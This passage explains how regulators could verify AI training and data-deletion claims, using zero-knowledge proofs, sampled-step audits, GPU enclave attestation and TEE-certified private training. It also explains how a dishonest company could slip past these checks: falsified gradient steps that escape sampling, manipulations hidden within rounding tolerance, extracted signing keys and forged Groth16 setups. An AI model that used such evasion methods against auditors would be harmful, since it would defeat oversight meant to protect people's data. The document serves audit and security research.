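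Proofs of served answers have advanced further. Xia and colleagues list an older system that took almost 15 minutes to process 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. A newer system from the company Attestable proves 53 tokens per second on a single H100 GPU for Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters.

Models in everyday use can be much larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion. Kimi K2 is nearly 80 times the size of the largest model in the LoRA proofs, and those proofs covered only changes to the small added matrices. Llama 3.1 is thousands of times larger than the networks for which researchers have proved ordinary training steps.

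Proving a LoRA step multiplies the computation by a thousand. If the same were true of a full run, proving a $100 million training run would cost about $100 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate of 500,000 times for current methods, which would bring the cost to $50 trillion.

The proposed design would avoid most of this by proving only selected steps. The company would commit to the data, program and starting parameters, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. An independent device would record hashes of the traffic between machines, so the company couldn't invent consistent results for training that never happened. The auditor would then pick steps, and the company would rerun them and prove that they matched, using the same floating-point arithmetic as the GPUs.

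The team estimate that the design would add 2–10% overhead during training and that a first working version would take about 36 months to build. They list 13 unsolved problems. The design relies on sampling, so it would probably miss a forger who falsified a single step.

### Attested training on GPUs

Trusted hardware takes far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, but large models need GPUs, and many GPUs, including NVIDIA's V100, A100 and RTX 4090, have no enclave. The H100 has one, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that it protects only the traffic between the GPU and the main processor, leaving the GPU's own memory and direct links to other GPUs unencrypted.

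The newer Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a customer can verify the whole system before trusting it. The main processor signs a measurement of the software, and the GPU supplies its own attestation report. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the reports pass verification.

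In large Blackwell systems, the machine's owner still runs the software that controls the switches between GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) points out that a customer can't yet include this software, its settings or its routing tables in the attestation. This matters to a regulator because the owner may be the company under investigation.

Attestation also identifies only the software that ran. To show which photographs it trained on, the company would need to run a program inside the enclave that hashes the dataset and includes the hash in the signed statement.

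*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to certify differentially private training using GPUs without enclaves. This kind of training limits how much each example can affect an update and then adds random noise. For language models, running all of the training in an enclave on the main processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training on GPUs, and for CIFAR-10 photographs it took about 20 times as long.

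In one design, the GPU calculates each example's gradient, shortens any that exceed a set length, and adds them up. The enclave keeps the model, generates the noise, updates the parameters, and recomputes randomly chosen parts of the GPU's work. This added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time for language models.

A dishonest company could secretly train a second model without noise, then have the GPU return false gradients that pull the official model towards it. If the enclave checks each step with probability q, the company gets away with m false steps with probability

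$$(1-q)^m$$

For q = 10% and m = 50, the chance that all the false steps go unnoticed is about 0.5%, but a single false step goes unnoticed 90% of the time. In the attacks that Ge's group tried, fewer than 50 false steps improved the model little or not at all, and membership inference tests showed no measurable extra leakage. For language models, 50 steps made up between 0.33% and 0.89% of the training run. The group doesn't claim that every attack with so few false steps would be harmless.

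The GPU and the enclave round differently, so the check again needs a tolerance, and whoever controls the GPU could hide a small manipulation within that tolerance at every step. The enclave therefore keeps a running total of the suspicious differences it finds and caps that total. It rejects a very large difference immediately.

The certificate shows that the company applied the promised privacy protection, which limits the influence of any one picture. It doesn't show that the company left a particular picture out.

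### What a valid proof leaves uncovered

Even if the company completes every stage in the woman's case and all the proofs are valid, her picture could still have shaped the new model. Before deleting the picture, the company could have used model A to generate artificial faces or label millions of licensed photographs, then put the results in the new dataset. It could also have used her picture to decide which photographs to keep or what learning rate to set. A commitment fixes the data from the moment it is made, but it can't show how the company prepared them. Luck's crafted datasets rely on the same limitation.

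Near-duplicates cause a similar problem, because cropping a picture or saving it again changes its hash. The company may also have a legitimate copy, such as a group photograph from a friend's account. Before the company could prove that no similar picture remains, it and the regulator would have to agree on what counts as similar.

A proof of fine-tuning also doesn't cover the model the company started with. If that model learned from the woman's picture, the company can truthfully prove that every fine-tuning step used other data. The proofs have to cover all training, starting from random parameters, which nobody can yet do for a large language model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with the first stage of training because if it can't be verified, nothing built on it can be either.

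The company under investigation may own the trusted hardware and have unlimited time to attack it. Weng's group exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or memory use, and attacks that divert a program from its intended path. They also don't consider secret copies of the data or the model. A company that extracted the signing key from a processor could sign any number of false statements, which would look exactly like real ones until somebody revoked the key.

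Mathematical proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions rather than on a chip. If the company could find two datasets with the same hash, it could commit to one and train on the other. Groth16, the proof system used in *zkUnlearner*, also needs a setup that generates secret numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs of false statements. The regulator therefore can't let the company run the setup alone. Eisenhofer's group chose Spartan, which doesn't need a secret setup.

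Both systems use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Xia and colleagues describe hash-based proof systems as "plausibly post-quantum". If someone broke the elliptic-curve systems, a proof with a reliable earlier timestamp would still be good evidence, as long as nobody could have forged it at the time.
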